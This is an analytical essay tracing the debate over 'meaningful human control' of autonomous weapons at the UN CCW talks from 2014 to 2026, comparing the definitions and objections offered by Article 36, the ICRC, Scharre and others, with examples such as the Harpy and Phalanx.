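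A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself has a lot of autonomy, but none in its critical functions if a person finds, tracks and fires at the target. Phalanx does much less by itself, yet in its automatic mode it performs all four critical functions. Under the British defence ministry's definition, a drone that finds and bombs tanks by itself might be merely "automated", but the ICRC's formula would count it as autonomous.

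"Critical functions" describes what a human must control, while "meaningful" describes how much control is required. The two expressions can be combined, and the ICRC asked delegates to clarify what meaningful human control was and whether the required level was the same in all circumstances. But the ICRC's formula starts from the weapon, while Article 36's starts from the attack. A sensor-fuzed shell has the same critical functions whether a crew fires it into a desert or a town, so a review of those functions alone would miss the greater danger to civilians in the town.

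The ICRC suggested that states share their legal reviews of existing weapons, but it did not call for a ban. It also asked whether states needed autonomy in the critical functions if a remotely controlled weapon could do the same job. That question is difficult for Arkin, because an operator at a safe distance is also less likely to shoot out of fear.

### The chair's report

Simon-Michel summarised the meeting on his own responsibility, so states did not have to endorse his text. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* quotes the two sentences about the phrase from his draft. According to the draft, many speakers stressed that the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy", while other delegations said it needed further study. He listed several possible ways forward, including exchanging information, developing best practices, a moratorium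 on research and a pre-emptive ban. By the coalition's count, only five delegations explicitly called for a ban.

Campaigners gave this more weight than the chair had. Wareham wrote of an "emerging consensus" and called meaningful human control the "primary point of common ground" at the meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* makes the same claim in the same words, but it is not independent evidence, because Reaching Critical Will is a project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which helped lead the coalition. Delegates could find the idea useful for discussion without agreeing to be bound by it. Some of the support was for similar ideas under other names, such as the "significant level of human control" that Mexico requested. Wareham did report that India and the United States seemed hesitant.

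In these sentences, Simon-Michel also does not say what humans are supposed to control. Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, and the coalition wanted it over targeting and attack decisions. A delegation could call "meaningful human control" useful without choosing between these. A few days after the meeting, Heyns, who had spoken there, referred to individual attacks as Article 36 had, telling the Arms Control Association that there had been much interest in control "over each attack".

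Britain had at least changed its wording. According to Wareham's notes, its delegation said it was committed to meaningful human control over all weapons. This was thirteen months after Article 36 had asked ministers what they meant by "human control", but the notes do not include a definition.

### Making an implicit rule explicit

The coalition kept calling for a ban that autumn. On 13 November, Goose (2014) told states in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting* that it was time to negotiate. Reaching Critical Will reported that states instead decided to hold another informal meeting, of up to five days, in April 2015. The coalition had wanted a formal group and four weeks of meetings.

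Boillot spoke at a coalition side event on the same day as Goose. Boillot (2014) argued in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* that existing law on the use of force implies human control but does not explicitly require it. People expect someone to control when, where and how a weapon is used. As weapons take over more of the work of finding and attacking targets, armies could gradually lower that expectation without breaking any written rule.

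She also filled the gap that Article 36 had left in May. In her account, meaningful human control includes predicting the outcome of an attack, which requires information about the military objective, the civilians nearby, how the weapon selects targets and what effects it will have. Someone must then weigh this information and decide whether to attack, on moral as well as legal grounds. A commander who knows that one shell in twenty will hit a tractor has predicted the outcome but still has to make that decision.

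Boillot wanted states to acknowledge that control over each attack was necessary and implicit in the law, and then to work out rules that would ensure it. She asked them to bring examples of how they manage weapons already in service that detect and engage targets, because these weapons "challenge" meaningful human control. She had asked for an explicit prohibition in May, but in November she asked for "clear new rules" and did not mention a ban, perhaps because more governments could agree to new rules.

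Boillot's request would have been worth making even if governments had replied that a requirement already in the law needs no new treaty, because states' public statements about what the law requires are evidence of customary law. But a state could give her the acknowledgement and change nothing. In May the United States had told the meeting that weapons do not make decisions, since people set the criteria and machines only apply them. A government that holds this view can say that every attack by an autonomous weapon is already under human control.

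## The dispute over what "meaningful" means, 2014–2026

By the end of 2014, a government could support meaningful human control and still disagree with Article 36 about nearly everything else. Critics partly blamed the phrase, complaining that people used it without saying what humans should control, that ordinary weapons would not meet the requirement, and that the wording was too vague for a treaty. In 2026 one critic argued that the phrase had helped stall the Geneva talks.

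### Control over what?

Many people who took up the phrase left out "over individual attacks". UNIDIR noticed this in 2014 and listed three things speakers might mean: control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. It thought any of the three could be valid, as long as speakers said which they meant. Moyes and Brehm had both attended a UNIDIR meeting on the subject that May, so its paper was not entirely an outsider's view.

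The Harpy, an Israeli munition, shows how much the choice among the three readings matters, though UNIDIR did not try them on a single weapon. The Harpy flies over a wide area looking for enemy radars and destroys one when it finds it, without anyone approving the target. Suppose an air force sends a Harpy to an uninhabited valley where a reconnaissance aircraft saw an air-defence radar ten minutes ago.

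If humans must control the weapon system, the Harpy probably meets that requirement, because trained people decide when and where to launch it and know what kind of signal it reacts to.

If meaningful human control requires humans to control the critical functions, a weapon that searches for a radar, selects it and attacks it on its own does not meet the standard, even in an empty valley.

If humans must control each individual attack, whether the Harpy is under meaningful human control depends on the launch. The crew knows what is in the valley and can predict what the Harpy will hit. The crew could not predict this if it sent the Harpy along a populated coast for several hours, because the enemy might have parked a radar beside a ferry terminal.

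An air force that owns Harpies would prefer the first reading. The second is the simplest rule, but it would outlaw Phalanx in its automatic mode. Article 36's reading corresponds most closely to the danger to civilians, but under it a buyer cannot tell from the weapon alone whether an attack with it will be legal.

Article 36 tried to settle the question in 2016 with *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates by Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Moyes. They described control at three stages. Before a war, people design and buy weapons and train their users. During it, commanders control attacks. Afterwards, courts and armies hold people to account. Roff and Moyes argued that control over attacks was the main requirement and the reason for the others. A general's orders for a whole campaign were not enough,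 they said, because the law requires a judgement at the lowest level, where somebody plans a particular attack. Under their account, a weapon could not go from one attack to the next without a new human order.

This specifies what humans must control, but much of the uncertainty is now about the word "attack". Roff and Moyes admitted that the law sets no practical limits for that term.

The coalition never settled on Article 36's reading either. Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, spoke of "meaningful human control over weapons systems" in its *Statement on Box V*, delivered in Geneva in March 2026. It probably did not intend to weaken the demand, but a Harpy meets that demand most easily under this reading.

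### The objection that ordinary weapons would fail

Paul Scharre, a fellow at CNAS, thought campaigners were discussing human control without considering how existing weapons work. In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (9 July 2014), he criticised the "minimum necessary standards for meaningful control" that ICRAC had presented to the CCW two months earlier. These required a commander or operator to be fully aware of the target area, have time to deliberate and be able to stop the attack quickly.

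Scharre argued that ICRAC had presented an ideal as a minimum standard. A weapon that falls below a minimum standard is unacceptable, but if states applied ICRAC's conditions strictly, Scharre wrote, they would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult", and nobody objects to most of those weapons. An artillery crew firing over a hill, for example, does not have full awareness of what is on the other side and can't call back the shell.

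Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, added that a standard that people have almost never met in war cannot show what is new about autonomous weapons. They described several modern cases in which they thought humans were in control, though in different ways. A fighter pilot shooting at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and everything he knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. A soldier bursting into a room has a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. A pilot bombing a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff officers and commanders did that before he took off. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that, like Phalanx, can fire without approval for each shot.

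The argument succeeds against ICRAC's wording, but probably not against what ICRAC meant. ICRAC did not want to abolish artillery. A crew cannot recall a shell, but its flight is short and it lands roughly where they aimed it. If a weapon chooses its target three hours after launch, the crew cannot recall it for those three hours and does not know at launch what the target will be. ICRAC could have applied its conditions only to weapons that select their own targets, which would have excluded most of Scharre's examples. A lack of objections to a weapon also proves little, since armies used landmines for decades before most states banned them.

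The objection largely does not apply to Article 36's wording, because the group had asked for "adequate" information rather than full awareness. Horowitz and Scharre called this the more appropriate standard and suggested that information is adequate if it lets a person judge whether his actions are lawful. They also thought that people could divide the knowledge between them, as long as each was accountable for his own part. On this view, a Reaper crew need not know why a truck is a target if an intelligence officer knows and is accountable for saying so. Article 36 had not made this clear in 2013.

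Article 36's 2013 list also did not include a way to abort an attack. In 2016 the group noted that existing law already calls for a capacity to cancel or suspend attacks, and added that a weapon operating over a longer period may need some means of timely intervention. Armies using ordinary shells and missiles already operate under that law, and the need for timely intervention hardly applies to a shell that lands within a minute or so.

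Article 36 had left open whether two accepted weapons, Phalanx in its automatic mode and the sensor-fuzed shell, would pass its test. Horowitz and Scharre thought the users of defensive systems like Phalanx had enough control, because they set the rules for their use, decide when to activate them and can turn them off.

Scharre preferred to ask who selects the specific target or group of targets, and sorted weapons by whether the human is in, on or out of the loop for that choice. The only two weapons he knew of that leave the human out of the loop were the Harpy and the PMK-2, a sea mine that releases a torpedo. His definition is clearer than ICRAC's, but it doesn't establish which weapons are acceptable. It also depends on whether the human can really intervene, and Sharkey and Human Rights Watch had doubted that an operator with a few seconds to act could.

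Scharre's history of such weapons supports Article 36 more than his criticism of campaigners might suggest. In the 1980s the US Navy had the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. The navy withdrew it in the 1990s. Scharre cited anecdotal reports from naval officers that the doctrine for using it was never well understood, and explained that crews had no good way of knowing where to fire it. If they had known where the Soviet ships were, they could have used an ordinary homing missile.

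The United States then developed LOCAAS, a munition that could search a wide area, but never deployed it. The version under development in 2014 had a human in the loop. The Harpy's successor, the Harop, also lets a person choose the target. Armed forces evidently have their own reasons for wanting information and a say in choosing the target, since a missile that hits the wrong thing wastes money and may kill people on their own side. Scharre expected enemy jamming to test this preference. Designers can restrict a weapon that loses contact with its operators to targets the operators have already chosen, or let it find others by itself.

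### Whether the phrase is too vague for a treaty

Horowitz and Scharre also warned that, without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude". Governments might all endorse it, believe they had solved the problem, and keep buying the weapons they wanted.

UNIDIR doubted that the phrase needed a precise definition, because states have put terms such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" into the law of war without defining them. UNIDIR could have added "excessive", on which the rule of proportionality depends.

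This is a good reply to the objection that an undefined term cannot be law, but the blinding laser negotiations show its limits. The general rule against unnecessary suffering gave campaigners a reason to ask for a ban on blinding lasers, but it did not settle whether the lasers were legal, and states needed a specific protocol to do that. "Meaningful human control" would probably work the same way, as a principle from which states could derive more exact rules.

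The people who coined the phrase said they had intended this. Roff and Moyes wrote that people had left the details open "so as to foster conversation and agreement". In its own paper that April, Article 36 claimed it had "always" presented the phrase as a way to structure a debate, not to conclude one. "Always" is too strong, because in April 2013 Article 36 had demanded that international law require meaningful human control and had listed what this involved. But from that November it did ask delegates to work out the content themselves.

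Both 2016 papers start from the premises that people broadly reject machines applying force without any human control, and that someone who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. Few governments have disputed either premise, although neither paper gives evidence for the first, which is a claim about public opinion. The premises rule out the worst cases but do not establish how much more than pressing a button is enough, which is the subject of the dispute.

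Article 36 was still willing to accept another adjective, since any of them would leave the same question open. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, while "appropriate" depends on the context and "effective" on the outcome. It also liked that the word suggested human meaning rather than something bureaucratic. Article 36 added that diplomats might dislike the phrase because states had not invented it. Some diplomats may have disliked it for that reason, but their objection still needs an answer.

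Both papers then list the elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information; timely human action, with the possibility of intervening; and accountability. Much of this list develops the three requirements from 2013. The main addition is the requirement for the technology itself, which Article 36 had left out.

Roff and Moyes wanted an operator to be able to find out what goals a system was pursuing and why it had acted as it did. They also wanted designers to consider the person who would actually use the controls, not an ideal user in a laboratory, and to build systems that would break down without causing a disaster.

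Article 36 divided the information a commander needs into three parts: the outcome she wants, how the weapon works and where it will operate. The second includes what the weapon will mistake for a target and what its warhead does. A missile that correctly identifies a tank may harm nobody else if it fires a narrow projectile, but a large explosive charge could kill people in nearby houses. The information also has to be recent, since people move and a commander may change her mind about the outcome she wants.

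Article 36 used the example of a weapon that attacks several vehicles in a group to illustrate the remaining difficulty. If the vehicles are close together in an area the commander knows about, one legal judgement may reasonably cover them all. As they spread out, she knows less about what is near each one, until she can no longer make a sensible legal judgement about the attack. Article 36 asked where this point lies and admitted that the law does not define it.

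Article 36 asked for timely human "judgement and action", while Roff and Moyes asked only for timely human action. They accepted that when a system works faster than people can, the intervention might come from "another system, process, or human", perhaps within picoseconds, which is too fast for any human. A program that shuts down a malfunctioning gun is a sensible safety device, but if it counts as human control, a government could claim that humans control a weapon even though nobody can affect it after launch.

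Numbers could remove some of the vagueness. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, recommended using time, geography and discernment to judge whether a weapon meets the standard of meaningful human control. States could express the first two in hours and square kilometres. UNIDIR pointed out that states had limited the active life of a weapon before, in the 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines, which requires unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. UNIDIR also saw that an army might get around a time limit by reactivating the weapon whenever its time ran out. A treaty would therefore have to require a new judgement, not just a new command, for each reactivation.

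Horowitz and Scharre's version of meaningful human control is close to Article 36's: operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to ensure that their actions are lawful, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon. But agreement on the elements would not settle a legal question they raised, which is whether such a standard adds to the existing law of war. On one view, it helps people comply with that law. On the other, which they called maximalist, it is a further requirement, and a weapon that fails it is illegal even if it could comply with every other rule.

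Horowitz and Scharre asked what problem would remain if a weapon could obey every other rule, and found three answers in the debate. A malfunction might leave nobody accountable. Some people also think humans should make the moral judgements involved in killing, even if a machine could reach a lawful result. And a faulty autonomous weapon might attack many wrong targets where an ordinary one would hit one. Horowitz and Scharre did not choose between the two views. Article 36's position lies somewhere between them, because it held that existing law already implies human judgement over each attack, but that armies would gradually weaken this requirement unless states made it explicit.

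### "Mindful" instead of "meaningful"

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) blamed the word "meaningful" for a major part of the deadlock in the CCW. He thought it was too vague, because some people took it to mean a hand on the trigger while others would count an engineer who had written the targeting code years before. He also thought it directed attention to the wrong things. Even if an army installs a switch to stop the weapon and names an officer to take the blame, the person at the controls may not be paying attention.

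Holland Michel proposed "mindful human control", under which the user must be present, conscious and undistracted. She should notice when she is too tired to decide, lacks information or trusts the computer too much. Designers could help, for example by requiring her to check with another source that no civilians are near a target before the weapon accepts her approval. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether she had been attentive. He conceded that it might be too late to replace the phrase "meaningful human control", but suggested that mindfulness could at least be a way to judge whether control had been meaningful.

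Two readers commented on the article. One thought armed forces would bypass mindfulness whenever it got in the way of an advantage. The other dismissed "mindful" as a synonym and wanted "absolute human control".

A better reply is that the coiners had already asked for much of this. Under their second premise, a person who presses a button without awareness is not in control, and Article 36 had required information about the target since 2013. Holland Michel's check for civilians would be a useful way to put that requirement into practice. But the word "mindful" does not avoid the older objections. He wrote that it is impossible to rush a mindful act, but a sailor with six seconds to stop a missile has to rush. Requiring a mindful operator also does not limit how far or how long the weapon may fly. A crew could launch a Harpy with full concentration and not know what it will hit two hours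 later.

The negotiations also make it hard to blame the word "meaningful" for the dispute. States later created the formal expert group that campaigners had asked for in 2014. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". The new expression was no clearer. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chairman had asked delegates whether it allowed people to exercise control indirectly in some situations, for instance before the system selected and attacked a target. Article 36 had asked British ministers much the same question in 2013, when they promised that naval personnel would set the parameters. The old phrase also remained in some use. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation at a consultation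 in January 2026 wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow for either "context-appropriate human judgement and control" or "meaningful human control".

At the next session, in March, the American delegation refused to accept "human control" with any adjective and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Varella coordinates Reaching Critical Will and supports a treaty, but her report identifies a specific proposal that other delegations opposed. Some states argued that "human control" does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the group should ask whether its safeguards would work in this century, not whether the words were old.

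Russia and the United States also opposed any new binding rules, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint that month. Because one objection can block a text in this forum, their opposition explains the lack of a treaty better than the vagueness of "meaningful" does. Vague wording may have made it easier for governments to delay, but the two countries would have had the same reasons to object to a treaty that used "mindful" instead.

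### Demands and wording in 2026

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition Article 36 belongs to, no longer asks for a ban on every fully autonomous weapon. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Article 36 made a similar proposal in November 2013, when it asked states to decide which autonomous weapons were unacceptable and ban those. The coalition's position could still allow Phalanx, which fires at missiles and aircraft. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the coalition, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International asked the CCW's November 2026 Review Conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

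The word "meaningful" would matter less if targeting people were banned. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The Ottawa treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in almost the same words. A reviewer could apply the proposed ban by looking at what sets the weapon off, without deciding how much its operator knew.

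The operator's control would still matter for weapons that attack objects. The ICRC wanted to limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. The chairman's earlier drafts included this limit, but the July 2026 draft omitted it and did not prohibit weapons that target people.

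In August the ICRC described that draft as requiring "human judgement and control". But after the experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, the chairman spoke of "control and human judgment", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). In this order, "human" no longer clearly describes the control. Turkey had already told the experts that these words set no new legal standard (another United Nations transcript), and Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. On 21 November the Review Conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).
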